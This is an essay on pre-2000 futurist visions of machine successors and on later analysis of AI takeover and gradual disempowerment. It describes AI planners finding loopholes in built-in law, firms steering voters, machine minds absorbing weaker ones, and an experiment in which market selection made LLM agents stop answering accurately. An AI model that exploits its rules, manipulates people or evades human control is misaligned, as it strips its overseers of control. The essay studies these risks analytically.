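# AI as a competitive economy of machine successors: futurist visions before 2000 and the turn to a single self-improving AI

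## Background: the writers, the two pictures and the terms

In the late 1980s and the 1990s, a few scientists and writers, most of them in the United States, tried to work out in some detail what would happen once machines could think as well as people. They expected machine successors, meaning artificial minds or copied human minds that would take over the work of biological humans and eventually their leading place. They disagreed about how many of these minds would matter. Hans Moravec, a roboticist, and Robin Hanson, an AI researcher who became an economist, described a competitive machine economy, in which many separately owned or independent machine minds trade and compete and none controls the rest. In a rival picture, a single program improves its own design until nothing else can keep up. The best-known essay by the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge fits neither picture, although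 later writers often group him with Moravec and Hanson.

The general idea is much older. In an 1863 letter to a New Zealand newspaper, the English novelist Samuel Butler argued that machines were evolving and that humans would one day be to machines what horses and dogs are to humans. In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about ever faster technical progress and an approaching "singularity" in human history. The British statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that machines could design better machines. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) quotes Ulam and Good, and remarks that von Neumann still seemed to be thinking of ordinary progress, not superhuman minds.

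### The three writers

Moravec built his first robot at the age of ten. His curriculum vitae, *Hans P. Moravec*, lists a Stanford doctorate in 1980, for a robot with a television camera that took about five hours to get through a cluttered obstacle course, and then 25 years as director of the Mobile Robot Laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University. He came to think that seeing and moving are much harder for a machine than chess or algebra, and he based his forecasts on the computing power that vision needs. Moravec (1993), in *The Age of Robots*, compared the nerve circuits of the human retina with comparable computer-vision programs. He estimated that matching the retina takes a billion computations per second, about what an average supercomputer of the time could do, and that matching the whole brain takes ten trillion. Machine calculation had been improving a thousandfold every twenty years.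 At that rate supercomputers would reach the brain's figure around 2020 and cheaper machines some time later, and Moravec allowed "less than fifty years". Moravec (1999), in *Robot*, kept to much the same schedule and predicted human-level machines by 2040.

Vinge (1944–2024) taught mathematics at San Diego State University until 2000, according to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Vinge, Vernor*, and wrote fiction on the side. Edge's *Vernor Vinge* lists *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992) and *A Deepness in the Sky* (1999) among his prize-winning novels. He first wrote about the Singularity in print in an opinion piece for the magazine *Omni* in January 1983, as he notes in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*. He uses the term for the point at which technology creates minds greater than human and our existing models of the world stop working. In the 1993 essay, he wrote that he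 would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. He named four ways it could happen: a thinking computer, a large network that "wakes up" along with its users, a very close link between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain.

Hanson came to economics late. According to his own page, *Robin D. Hanson*, he has master's degrees in physics and philosophy and spent nine years as a research programmer at Lockheed and NASA. George Mason University's *Robin D Hanson* dates his doctorate in social science to 1997 and his arrival on its economics faculty to 1999. *If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994), the essay for which futurists first knew him, predates the doctorate by three years. In a footnote, he bases his impression that AI is very hard on "9 years of A.I. research" and adds that many AI researchers disagree. He thought he could supply something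 that both futurists and economists lacked. In *The Economics of Science Fiction*, he complains that technically careful futurists make laughable assumptions about economics, and that economists almost never consider what a specific future technology would do.

The main texts came out in this order:

- October 1988: Moravec's first book, *Mind Children*, from Harvard University Press.
- March 1993: Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a talk for a NASA-sponsored symposium. The conference volume also contains Moravec's "The Universal Robot".
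- June 1993: Moravec's *The Age of Robots*.
- March 1994: Hanson's *If Uploads Come First*.
- June 1998: Hanson's "Is a singularity just around the corner?", on what it would take for economic growth to become explosive.
- October 1998: Hanson's "Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence", a model in which machines first raise wages and later can make them fall.
- November 1998: Moravec's *Robot*, which some catalogues list under 1999.
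- February 1999: Moravec's informal report "Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity".

### The Extropian circle

Much of this writing passed through one small group, the Extropians. Max More, a philosophy graduate from England who had moved to Los Angeles, edited their magazine, *Extropy*, named after a word he used as the opposite of entropy. More (1997), in *Extropy Institute information*, dates the magazine to 1988 and the Extropians e-mail list to 1991. Extropians wanted to use technology to overcome ageing, death and the limits of human intelligence, and wanted free markets and voluntary associations to take over the useful functions of government. McClellan (1995), in *The Tomorrow People*, a cover story for the London *Observer*, put the movement at about 360 paid-up members, with another 500 people following the list, and ranked Hanson first among the magazine's thinkers.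 McClellan found the Extropians rather funny, but also wrote that scientists in respectable American laboratories were discussing the same ideas.

The magazine reviewed *Mind Children* in its second issue, according to the wiki page Reboil's *Extropy*, and later published two articles by Moravec. One was "Pigs in Cyberspace", which the contents page of Extropy Institute's *Extropy n.2* (1993) lists just above an article by Hal Finney on electronic cash. The proceedings of the institute's first conference, in spring 1994, reprinted *The Age of Robots*. Hanson's upload essay appeared in *Extropy* in 1994. In the acknowledgements, he thanks Moravec and Vinge for comments on earlier drafts and says that many of the discussions behind the essay took place on the Extropians list. The *Journal of Transhumanism* started in 1998 and was later renamed the Journal of Evolution and Technology. According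 to the journal's archive, its first volume included a paper by Moravec on computer hardware, and its second included one by Hanson on growth.

Vinge also cites Moravec's *Mind Children* for the steady growth of computing power. He reports that most participants at an August 1992 workshop accepted Moravec's estimate that hardware as powerful as the brain was ten to forty years away. Thinking Machines Corporation, where Moravec was finishing a sabbatical year, hosted the workshop. From the same hardware trend, Moravec predicted a series of robot generations, each taking about a decade, while Vinge expected the human era to end within a month or two of the breakthrough, or even a day or two.

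In 1998 Hanson tried to start a serious debate about Vinge's idea. He invited 34 people to comment for *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, including Moravec, Good, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky became the best-known advocate of a seed AI, a program built to improve its own design repeatedly until it is far beyond human ability, though it may start out less able than a human. Thirteen people sent comments, including Bostrom and Yudkowsky but not Moravec or Good. An open debate followed on the Extropians list from 6 to 20 September. Partway through it, Hanson complained that many people expected a big, fast change but few agreed on what it was or why they expected it. Yudkowsky (1998), in *Re: Singularity: Human AI to superhuman*, quoted the complaint and replied that he did not see the problem. Many of the list's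 members were free-market enthusiasts, but they discussed both upload economies and the seed AI, and belonging to the list did not commit anyone to either.

### Uploads, explosions and takeoffs

Hanson's version of the competitive machine economy is based on uploads. An upload is a working computer model of a particular human brain, which behaves as that person would and can be copied. Hanson thought that to make one, researchers would need a model of small brain units (synapses, cells or clusters of cells) good enough to predict how each unit's state changes as it interacts with others. They would also need a way to take a real brain apart and record every unit, its state and its connections. On a fast enough computer, the complete model should respond to the same inputs with the same sort of outputs as the original brain. Nobody would have to know how the brain produces thought. Hanson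 compares the job to moving a program onto a new kind of computer, which a programmer can do without understanding the program if she knows the language it is written in. This is why he thought uploads might arrive while AI built from scratch was still out of reach. He left doubters to debate whether an upload would feel anything, since it would act as if it did either way.

Because an upload is software, copying one trained as a lawyer produces a second trained lawyer as soon as there is another computer to run it. Hanson argued that competition among copies would push pay down towards a subsistence wage, which just covers a worker's running costs. For an upload, these are mainly hardware, energy and loan payments. Moravec's economy consists of robots and fully automated companies, whose taxes support humanity in retirement. It also includes Exes, his word for former humans and former companies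 that have left Earth and its laws and redesign themselves freely. Both writers give a large role to selection, the process by which the kinds of mind that gain resources and copy themselves become more common, whether or not anyone intended it.

The picture of one self-improving program goes back to Good, whom Vinge quotes at length. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, which would lead to an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. Good wrote that such a machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

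That argument is about speed. It does not require one machine to stay ahead of all others, since several ultraintelligent machines in different hands could each design successors. Good's condition about docility also leaves the fate of humans open. People who expect a seed AI to win further claim that the program which starts the runaway finishes it alone. The outcome would then be what Bostrom calls a singleton, a world with one decision-maker at the top that no rival can effectively challenge. A world government that could put down any revolt would also be a singleton, even with billions of people living under it. A program running on a million computers still counts as one decision-maker if it pursues one set of goals.

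In a soft takeoff, machines go from human-level to far superhuman over years to decades, long enough for parliaments to pass laws and for competitors to copy what works. In a hard takeoff, the change takes hours to months. Both terms were in use by the 1998 debate.

### Three questions that do not answer one another

People who argue about machine successors often treat three questions as one: how many agents there will be, how fast the change will come, and what will happen to humans. A few invented cases show how different these questions are.

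Suppose the world's governments agree by treaty to run a single planning program, and engineers improve it a little every year for sixty years, until no state or company could resist it. The program would then be a singleton that arrived by a soft takeoff. The people living under it might be thriving, or they might be well-fed dependents with nothing left to decide, and we couldn't tell which from the number of agents.

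Suppose somebody publishes the full design of a human-level mind, and ten thousand firms and hobbyists start running it on computers they already own. The copies improve themselves at about the same rate, and within a month all of them are far beyond any human. This is a hard takeoff, but it produces ten thousand agents with none in the lead. How people fare afterwards may depend on whether the courts still enforce share ownership.

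Both pictures could end in human extinction. In one, competing machine companies might bid up the price of land and power over three centuries until the last people could not afford to grow food, without any company intending them harm. In the other, a single program might kill everyone within a week to free up space.

The answers can still be evidence for one another. A very fast takeoff gives rivals less time to catch up, so it makes a single winner more likely. But that link is a claim someone has to defend, and the case of the published design shows one way it could fail. The positions of the 1990s, with the seed AI for comparison, come out like this:

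| | How many agents | How fast | What becomes of humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | Many companies, later many Exes | Decades | A comfortable retirement on Earth, with hard competition in space |
| Hanson | Many uploads, perhaps copies of a few people | A sudden start, then as fast as the economy can absorb them | Wages fall, owners of capital can get richer |
| Vinge | Left open | Possibly days or months | Anything from extinction to kind treatment |
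| Seed AI | One | Hours to months, in the usual version | Depends on the program's goals |

The words "soft" and "hard" do not suit Hanson's scenario very well. They describe how quickly machines pass beyond human intelligence, but his uploads begin exactly as intelligent as the people they were copied from, and the abrupt change is in their number. He calls their arrival a sharp transition because large sums start to flow as soon as an upload can earn enough to cover its costs. After that, the upload population grows only as fast as people can arrange loans, build artificial brains and bodies, and learn new jobs.

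## Moravec's robot economy and the retirement of humankind

Moravec's economic forecast depends on a timetable for robot development. He expected robots to repeat the evolution of animal minds, gaining a few abilities at a time, in four generations of about ten years each. *The Age of Robots* gives each generation a date and a computing speed in MIPS (millions of instructions per second). His 1999 article *Rise of the Robots* keeps the order but raises the speeds.

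| Generation | Dates (1993) | New ability | MIPS in 1993 | MIPS in 1999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reptile level | 2000–2010 | Gets around, finds and handles objects | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Mammal level | 2010–2020 | Learns from success and failure | 30,000 | 100,000 |
| Primate level | 2020–2030 | Rehearses tasks in a simulated world | 1 million | 5 million |
| Human level | 2030–2040 | Reasons and understands language | 3 million | 100 million |

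Moravec (1991), in *The Universal Robot*, explained the stages with a robot that bangs its elbow on a cabinet while making beef Stroganoff. A reptile-level robot keeps banging it until the owner finds it another place to work or the software company sends a fix. A mammal-level robot has several numerically weighted ways of doing each step, such as chopping with the right hand or the left. A "pain" program lowers the weight of whatever the robot did just before a collision, and a "pleasure" program raises weights when things go well, so after enough collisions the robot switches hands. A primate-level robot practices the dish many times in a simulation of that kitchen, so it gets it right on the first real attempt. The human-level robot adds a program that reasons from the simulation's tidy description of the scene. It could take an instruction as broad as "earn a living" and work out the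 steps itself.

### Raising the estimate

The 1993 figure for a human-level robot was oddly low, less than a third of Moravec's own estimate for the brain of ten trillion operations per second, or 10 million MIPS. A year later, Moravec (1994), in *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, raised the robot's figure to 30 million MIPS. It later rose to 100 million MIPS because he changed how he scaled up from the retina to the whole brain. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalled that he had first counted neurons, then switched to volume because brain neurons tend to be much larger than retinal ones.

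The 1999 article estimates the brain's computing power by scaling up from the retina by weight. The retina checks about a million small patches of the image for an edge or a movement, ten times a second. An efficient program needs at least 100 instructions per check, or a billion instructions a second (1,000 MIPS). The retina's processing layer weighs 0.02 grams and the brain 1,500 grams, 75,000 times as much. That gives 75 million MIPS, which Moravec rounded to 100 million. The revised estimate hardly changed his predicted dates, because computing had become cheaper faster than he had assumed in the 1980s.

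In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) argued that AI programs improve as quickly as researchers get faster machines. In a comment on the paper, the Swedish researcher Anders Sandberg doubted that the retina, on which Moravec had based his estimate, was typical of the brain. Sandberg started instead from the links between columns of cells in the cortex and estimated that matching the brain would take 10 billion MIPS, a hundred times Moravec's figure. A hundredfold error would delay the result by only about seven years if computing power for a given price doubled every year, as Moravec thought it was doing in the 1990s.

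Hanson (1998), in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, questioned whether hardware was what limited progress in AI. Progress had followed computer speed in chess and in image and speech recognition, but many AI researchers had avoided those fields because they thought computing power was the limit there. In the fields they chose, they believed that programs lacked knowledge, which a faster machine does not supply. Moravec granted that other bottlenecks would appear in extreme cases, but held that computing power was the main one under existing conditions. The language models of the 2020s suggest that Moravec was closer to the truth, since they acquired their knowledge by using enormous computing power to train on text.

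### The timetable in 2026

Computer hardware has improved about as fast as Moravec predicted. He expected a $1,000 personal computer to reach 100 trillion operations a second by about 2030. A top gaming graphics card released in 2025 for about $2,000 already does roughly that many simple calculations a second.

Robots are behind Moravec's schedule, which had primate-level machines at work by now. He was right about small robot vacuum cleaners that learn their way around a home and return to a dock to recharge, and millions of people own one. Driverless taxis also carry paying passengers in a number of cities. But ordinary households still don't buy the robot he expected by 2010, which would be as big as a person and able to dust, deliver packages and take out the rubbish.

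Moravec expected reasoning and language to come last, but they came early. He always thought reasoning was the easier part, but he expected language programs to get much of their understanding from robots' experience of the physical world. Instead, language models learned mostly from text, and by 2026 they were writing software and proving research-level theorems without ever having handled a physical object. He also misjudged who would pay for AI. *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* (Moravec, 1998) asked why anyone would tie up a rare $20 million supercomputer to make one imitation human when millions of real ones were available cheaply. Companies now build AI data centres that cost billions of dollars.

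The change of order matters for Moravec's politics because, under his timetable, voters would have had a couple of decades to settle who would get the money while robots were useful but still rather stupid. Machines that could draft tax laws, or speeches opposing them, were supposed to come later.

### Robots earn but do not shop

Earlier automation put people out of work, and it took long political struggles to shorten working hours and spread the jobs around again. Moravec thought robots would displace labour so broadly that the average working day would have to shrink to practically nothing. People would move into services instead, until almost everyone worked to amuse other people while robots ran farming and manufacturing.

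Moravec saw a flaw in this. Today a factory worker spends some of his wages at the barber's, and the barber spends that money on food and clothes. If robots replace factory workers, the barber still buys bread from an automated bakery, but the bakery pays no wages and its robots don't need haircuts. Barbers, singers and teachers can keep buying from one another, but every purchase of bread takes money out of their circle and nothing brings it back. The price of bread falls, both because it costs less to make and because customers have less to spend. In what Moravec calls the "ridiculous extreme", robots fill warehouses with goods that nobody can afford.

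He corrected this picture himself, noting that automated firms still have shareholders, who collect dividends and can spend them on services such as haircuts. The economy would then resemble a feudal one, with robots in place of serfs and capital in place of land, and people without shares would try to sell something to the shareholders.

Even the corrected version overlooks that automated firms can be customers too. An automated bakery can spend its earnings on electricity, ovens and research, all from other automated firms, and those firms can do the same. Firms would not keep making bread they couldn't sell when there were paying orders for mining equipment. The danger is therefore more that the economy carries on without human customers than that it stops for lack of them.

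James Albus, who headed the automation division of the US National Bureau of Standards, did not expect a shortage of work any time soon. In a paper for a July 1981 workshop, printed in the Office of Technology Assessment's *Exploratory Workshop on the Social Impacts of Robotics* (1982), he argued that the amount of work is not fixed. An industrial robot cost $30,000 to $80,000 to buy and install, which he counted as two to four years of work for somebody, and he thought converting the world's factories would keep millions of people busy for generations. Events so far have fit Albus's view better than Moravec's. Moravec told an interviewer in 1995 that European unemployment was around 15 per cent and would essentially never come down again, but in recent years the rate in the European Union has been about 6 per cent. That doesn't refute Moravec's argument, which is about machines that can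 do everything, but the unemployment he pointed to was not the start of a permanent loss of work.

### A pension that starts at birth

Moravec did not think a majority with votes and plenty of free time would put up with a small class of idle heirs. His remedy was to expand US social security. The program was originally presented as a savings fund, but in practice it moves money from workers to retired people, and he expected it to need help from general taxes once the baby boomers retired. Congress could gradually increase that help with taxes on robot industries and keep lowering the retirement age until it reached birth. He liked the word "pension" because he was describing the retirement of the whole human race. In *Superhumanism*, Platt's 1995 *Wired* interview, he summarized the plan as taxing the corporations and paying everyone social security for life.

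Moravec did not think people would be miserable without work. Hunter-gatherers in a good climate could find several days' food in an afternoon, and he considered stress and overwork products of civilisation. His modern examples were Switzerland and the Gulf oil states, where foreign workers do the work that robots would do.

Albus wanted to give people shares instead of a pension. Moravec dates the proposal to the early 1980s, but Albus had already written about the subject for the magazine *Analog* in *The Economics of the Robot Revolution* (1975). In a 1981 paper he suggested employee share plans, semi-public mutual funds, and letting individuals own robots and hire them out. If everyone owned the equivalent of one or two robots, nobody would depend on a job. He called the general scheme Peoples' Capitalism. In his summary in *A Computational Theory of Mind*, the government invests public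 money in profitable enterprises and pays the returns to all citizens as equal dividends.

In a hypothetical country of a million people, a 40 per cent tax on the profits of robot firms funds pensions of 20,000 crowns a year. When the firms earn 10 billion crowns, the tax raises 4 billion, enough for 200,000 people, or roughly everyone over 65. At 25 billion in profits, it pays for half the population, and the retirement age drops to about 45. At 50 billion, everyone gets a pension from birth.

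Suppose there are five firms by then, each earning 10 billion crowns and keeping 6 billion after tax. A neighbouring state with 50,000 inhabitants taxes firms at 10 per cent. A firm that moves there pays 1 billion in tax and another billion in extra transport costs, so it keeps 8 billion. Three firms move. The tax at home then raises 8 billion, or 8,000 crowns a person, while the neighbour collects 3 billion, or 60,000 crowns a person. To win the firms back, the first country has to let them keep 8 billion too, so it cuts its tax to 20 per cent and the pension to 10,000 crowns. If the neighbour then abolishes its tax, the first country can charge each firm only what it would cost to leave, 1 billion, and the pension falls to 5,000 crowns.

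Moravec expected large countries to matter less and small "tribes" to levy the taxes. He wrote that tribes which taxed too heavily would lose their corporations and learn to expect less. This didn't worry him, because he expected prices to collapse. If robots halve the price of everything, 10,000 crowns buys what 20,000 used to. This reasoning works for food and furniture, but not for land in pleasant places, because robots can't make more of it.

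Taxing sales where customers live is the usual defence against tax flight, since customers don't move as easily as head offices, but it could not fund the whole pension. If people have no other income, they can spend at most what the pension pays them, and a tax that takes only part of that spending raises less than the pension costs. The rest has to come from the firms' other earnings, largely from trade with one another, which they can move abroad. A treaty on a minimum tax would help, but although Moravec mentions votes on "pan-tribal matters", he does not describe a body that could set such a tax.

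Albus's shares provide a more reliable income when firms move abroad. If a public trust owns 40 per cent of all five firms, it collects the same 20 billion in dividends wherever they have their offices, provided that foreign courts respect its ownership. But if new rivals in which the trust owns nothing take half the business, its dividends also fall by half, unless it has saved part of its income to buy shares in them. Shares also differ from a pension because their owner may be able to sell them. Moravec mentions people who squander their birthright and have to work for others, but does not explain what work they would find.

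### Votes, built-in law, police and antitrust

By 1999 Moravec no longer counted on human owners to control the firms, which left control to politics and law. His article of that year predicts whole corporations without human employees or investors, and *Robots* (1999), The Futurist's notice of his book *Robot*, describes companies that people own "only nominally".

Only humans would vote in Moravec's robot economy. He saw no precedent or motive for giving robots the vote, which he called one of the few advantages people would keep. The voters' main job would be to protect their pensions. Moravec had few qualms about the robots' position. He reasoned that enslaving humans takes force and constant watching because their inherited needs conflict with servitude, but engineers can build a robot that enjoys serving.

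A vote is worth something only if the voter's opinions are more or less her own, and Moravec's own predictions cast doubt on that. He expected firms competing for customers to build ever better models of human psychology and to steer people with small cues, "like adults redirecting toddlers". He was writing about shopping, but a firm that can get a person to want a holiday on Mars can probably also get her to want a lower corporate tax, which would be worth more to the firm. *The Age of Robots* proposes no rule against political persuasion by firms. Such a rule would be hard to write, since a company that truthfully explains why it might leave the country is also influencing an election.

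The second safeguard would work inside the companies. Moravec imagined that a powerful planning system would run each firm, while much simpler modules decided which outcomes counted as good or bad. Humans could require those modules to contain all of corporate law, including human rights and antitrust provisions, with weights to settle conflicts between provisions. He compared this to Isaac Asimov's fictional Laws of Robotics. A company built this way would have no wish to cheat and would willingly go out of business rather than break the law.

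Moravec admitted that such companies might find "creative interpretations" of their laws, and thought a period of tuning would fix this. His own account of planning programs suggests otherwise. Earlier in the essay, he praises theorem provers because, given enough time, they will find any solution that exists, with whatever "subtlety and deviousness" it takes. A planner like that will also find any gap in the rules it works under. The people doing the tuning would then have to notice that a plan they can barely follow goes against what the lawmakers meant, and do so again for each new product and redesign. Moravec expected computers to take over law and policy-making as well. Tuning would work best early on, while the machines were still simple enough to check, so the order in which abilities arrive matters.

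Moravec proposed police clauses to deal with companies that went wrong anyway, through accident or human malice. These clauses, part of every firm's built-in law, would commit law-abiding firms to act together against an outlaw, by refusing to do business with it or by force. This could work well against a single rogue, but it would not correct a mistake that all the firms shared. They might well share one, because they would all carry the same body of law. If that law defined "taxable income" badly, every company would find the same loophole, and none would look like an outlaw to the rest.

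Antitrust clauses would limit collusion and make overgrown companies split up, so that there would always be many of them. Moravec valued this for safety, because no firm could become strong enough to ignore the others. But these clauses are in tension with the police clauses. Firms must be able to act together quickly and forcefully against an outlaw but never against the taxpayers' representatives, and somebody has to distinguish the two kinds of joint action. Competition also worsens the other problems. Companies study human psychology to win customers from their rivals, and they look for cheaper jurisdictions because their rivals do. Competition would also push them to move their research off the planet, where human law has less force. A monopoly could leave people alone because it would have no rivals, though no one could make it do so.

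When Platt objected that this was a second set of rules to deal with robots breaking the first set, and that the system still looked unstable, Moravec agreed: "It is unstable." He said everything would depend on how people built it, and that writing the laws for these machines would be the most important thing humanity ever did, a task for the best minds of the 21st century. This is a fair answer, but it makes the comfortable retirement depend on a huge body of law that nobody has written, whereas Moravec sometimes said it would only take common sense from voters.

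### Voters whom the economy does not need

Moravec's critics in the 1990s mostly attacked his cheerfulness about human extinction. A more searching objection to the retirement scheme came three decades later, when Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argued in *Position*, a conference paper better known as "Gradual Disempowerment", that humanity could lose control through small, ordinary improvements in AI, without any sudden takeover. People now influence the economy, culture and the state partly through deliberate means such as voting and buying, and partly because these systems need them. A government that ruins its population, for example, loses its workers, soldiers and taxpayers. As AI replaces human work and thought, that need disappears and the deliberate means weaken too. Losing influence over one system also weakens people's influence over the others, because economic power shapes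 politics and culture, and cultural change alters politics and the economy. Eventually, they argue, people may be unable to regain their influence.

Moravec's scheme is weakest where it has people keep the vote after the economy no longer needs them. In his account, firms depend on "choosy human customers" for most of their income. But once people live entirely on a pension funded by taxes on the firms, the firms as a group are only getting back money they paid in tax. Each firm still wants its share of the customers, but the firms together would be no poorer if the tax and the customers both disappeared. Because people's power as customers depends on the tax law, that power can't be what keeps the law in place.

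His own examples support the same conclusion. Saudi Arabia does not elect its national government, and the emir of Kuwait suspended the elected parliament in 2024. In Moravec's favour, these states do share oil money with their citizens, so rulers who don't need their people's labour may still look after them. But the citizens have little power to insist on their share. Switzerland is a thorough democracy, and Moravec notes that most people there work.

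*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a reply to the paper, disputes that all of humanity would lose out. It agrees that power could end up with a fairly small number of owners, executives and officials, but asks why the few dozen people in charge of the leading countries and companies would compete so hard that they lost control themselves, if AI systems do what their owners want. This is a good objection, and it makes human extinction by this route look less likely. But Moravec's pensioners could still lose out to those few people. He dismissed rule by a few capitalists because he thought the majority would vote it away, so his scenario also depends on the majority's votes still having power.

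A clever adviser is a natural defence against clever persuasion. Kulveit (2025), in *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement*, considers a world where each person has an AI representative loyal only to them. He thinks this would help somewhat but would not solve the problem, because states and corporations also pursue goals and would have AI too. Moravec imagined something similar, a household robot that explains why its owner shouldn't do what she wants, "because it loves you". In his economy that robot is a consumer product, and the company that makes it also pays the tax.

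Retired people today live on pensions and property, and most governments leave them alone. They are secure partly because working people expect to be old one day and want the rules to be kept. In a society where everyone has retired, no humans are left in that position, so retirees' security depends on the law built into the firms. Companies that follow this law pay willingly, and voters need little leverage over them. If the law weakens, voters can raise the tax rate, but they would need other machines to collect the tax.

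## Selection among free machines: what competition does when no law binds

In Moravec's vision, firms on Earth compete under laws that voters write. He expected space to have no voters and, before long, no binding law, and he thought selection would then determine which minds filled the solar system. As long as copies resemble their originals and some kinds of mind spread faster than others, selection happens without anyone planning it.

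Market competition under law also selects, but the law limits the ways of winning. A baker can ruin a rival by selling cheaper bread, but she may not burn down his shop, and after his bankruptcy he still has his life and his vote. War is also different, because its participants fight deliberately and can end it with a treaty. Selection can work even between groups that never meet. If two colonies of machines start at the same size, and one grows by 2 per cent a year and the other by 3 per cent, the second will be about 17,000 times as large as the first after a thousand years.

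Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, set up selection among AI agents that could not plan for it, because nobody told them the rules or how they were doing. Each run had twenty copies of one language model, which differed only in their written instructions. In each of 25 rounds, the agents did the same sum with five-digit numbers and earned 100 units of money for any answer, right or wrong. In one market, a wrong answer cost 500 units. In the other, mistakes cost nothing, but agents paid one unit for every token (a word or piece of a word) they wrote. Whenever an agent went bankrupt, a new agent replaced it, with a reworded copy of a profitable agent's instructions.

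Accuracy rose from 37 to 94 per cent in the first market and fell from 37 to 10 per cent in the second, where the surviving instructions included lines such as "Silence is mandatory". In eight of the second market's ten runs, every agent left at the end descended from a single founder. Accuracy tended to rise in a comparison group where the program replaced agents at random, so rewording alone doesn't explain the fall. Because the researchers supplied the bankruptcies and the copying, the experiment shows what selection can do once it is running but gives little evidence of how easily it starts.

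### Why firms and people leave Earth

Moravec thought two pressures would push firms into space. Voters would heavily tax large, dangerous plants, and customers on Earth would demand so many new products that no firm could survive without enormous research projects. Space has plenty of sunlight, and its vacuum is harmless to machines. A small "seed" colony could land on an asteroid and use local material to build a facility of almost any size. At first it would be a research division that sends product designs to Earth and receives market news. If the parent company failed, the division would become what Moravec calls an Ex.

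In Moravec's scheme, humans could choose to become Exes. He wanted people on Earth to stay within broad biological limits, because a person rebuilt as an expandable robot could do great damage and would have no corporate law built in. Anyone who wanted to exceed those limits would have to give up legal status as a human, including the vote, the pension, police protection and the right to live on Earth. In return, they would get a severance payment large enough for a comfortable homestead in space. Voters might also let a person leave one copy behind, altered so that it preferred to stay.

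Former humans would never have had any built-in law. In former companies it would fade, partly because little would trigger it far from people and taxes, and partly because the companies would keep redesigning themselves with no voters to direct the changes. Moravec imagined these Exes forming an ecology like the life in a drop of pond water. Some would defend territory near the planets, others would leave for the stars, and parasites would evolve from parts of larger beings. He expected most conflicts to end in compromises or mergers, but an Ex that fell behind its neighbours was "likely to be eaten", and another would use its matter, energy and useful thoughts. The same might routinely happen to people who stayed too long on slow Earth before leaving.

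Moravec argues that Exes, though they can redesign themselves at will, are still subject to Darwinian selection because their foresight is limited. An Ex has to predict how it will get on with other Exes, some of them more complex than itself, and a prototype reveals only short-term problems. Exes that make big mistakes, or too many small ones, die out, and the lucky few that mostly choose correctly start the next generations.

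Moravec also expected space to develop faster than Earth's tame economy, which would make Earth harder to defend. He suggested that law-abiding firms could extend their police clauses to protect Earth from activity elsewhere in the solar system. But those firms would pay taxes and split up whenever they grew too large. The Exes would do neither, so the defenders would probably fall further behind every decade.

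### From homesteads to pure computation

Moravec (1992) argued in *Pigs in Cyberspace* that the struggle for territory would change as the unclaimed frontier shrank. Success would depend more and more on making better use of the matter one already had, which he compared to the miniaturisation of computers. Physical homesteading would gradually turn into computation, until all activity in the inhabited universe was part of some calculation.

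He roughly estimated how much room this would create. He allowed 10^18 bits for a human mind with a simulated body and surroundings, so a city of a million people needs 10^24 bits. The solar system has about 10^56 atoms, so at a hundred atoms per bit it could hold 10^30 such cities, far more than the number of stars in the visible universe.

The minds in this cyberspace work for memory and computing time. Some convert raw matter into computers, and others sell inventions, act as agents or banks, or make art. Those that don't produce enough to pay for their upkeep shrink and disappear, or merge with others. A copied human mind would do badly because it has to pay for a simulated body and for translating everything it deals with into pictures and objects. It could save money by dropping the body, and then by replacing its inner processes with better programs bought from AIs. Moravec wrote that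 by the end, the mind "could in no sense be considered any longer human".

The minds in this story trade rather than prey on each other, which means that somebody or something secures their property in memory and computing time. Human minds still vanish, because they cost too much to run. Rules against theft would protect a slow mind from its neighbours' violence, but it would still have to pay the same price for memory as they do.

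### Reputation, trade and constitutions

Even so, Moravec expected some decency to survive. A human can maintain personal relationships with about two hundred others, but Exes would have memories like those of credit bureaus, with room for billions. An Ex that cheated would be known everywhere as a cheat for as long as it lived, possibly forever, while trustworthy Exes would find it much easier to join profitable exchanges and joint ventures.

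This argument holds for parties of similar strength. But suppose a large Ex earns 5 units a year by trading with a small neighbour that owns 100 units of matter and machinery. If the large Ex can increase whatever it owns by 10 per cent a year, absorbing the neighbour brings in 10 units a year, twice as much as trade did. Concern for its reputation deters the large Ex only if the business other Exes would withdraw, together with the resources spent on the takeover, outweighs the extra 5 units a year. A medium-sized Ex with many partners would probably lose more than it gained, but one that already owned most of the region would not, because the others would have too little business to withhold.

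Perfect memory may not help the small ones. An Ex could keep every promise to its equals and absorb every weak neighbour. Its reputation would accurately reflect both, but its equals would have no reason to stop trading with it. Tomasik (2013) similarly concluded in *The Future of Darwinism* that cooperation among the powerful will probably last because it helps them succeed, but compassion for the powerless may not.

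Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, worked out a mathematical version in which the weaker party is humanity. Every copy of an AI system either spends a fraction c of its resources on helping humans or spends everything on multiplying. In each generation there is a probability p of a failure that hits all the copies at once. Humans then repair some of them. If humans always recognise the helpful copies, repair only those and give no other reward, the share of helpful copies that selection favours is

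share = p/c − (1 − p) × (own repair capacity ÷ human repair capacity),

with a floor of zero and a ceiling of one. With a 2 per cent chance of failure and help that costs 10 per cent of resources, the share is 20 per cent as long as the AI can't repair itself at all. If its own capacity is a tenth of the human one, the share falls to about 10 per cent. At roughly a fifth, it reaches zero. General gratitude towards AI doesn't change this, because selfish systems benefit from it as much as helpful ones do. Applied to Exes, the result suggests that the weak are safe while the strong need something that only the weak can provide, and will provide only to those who treat them well.

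A small Ex might have a cruder defence. *Space races* (Sandberg 2018) pointed out that a civilisation able to turn matter into energy could burn its own matter rather than let an invader have it. The invader would then use up resources on the attack and gain nothing. This could deter a neighbour that wants only resources, if the small Ex can act before the attacker overwhelms it, but not a neighbour that wants to destroy it.

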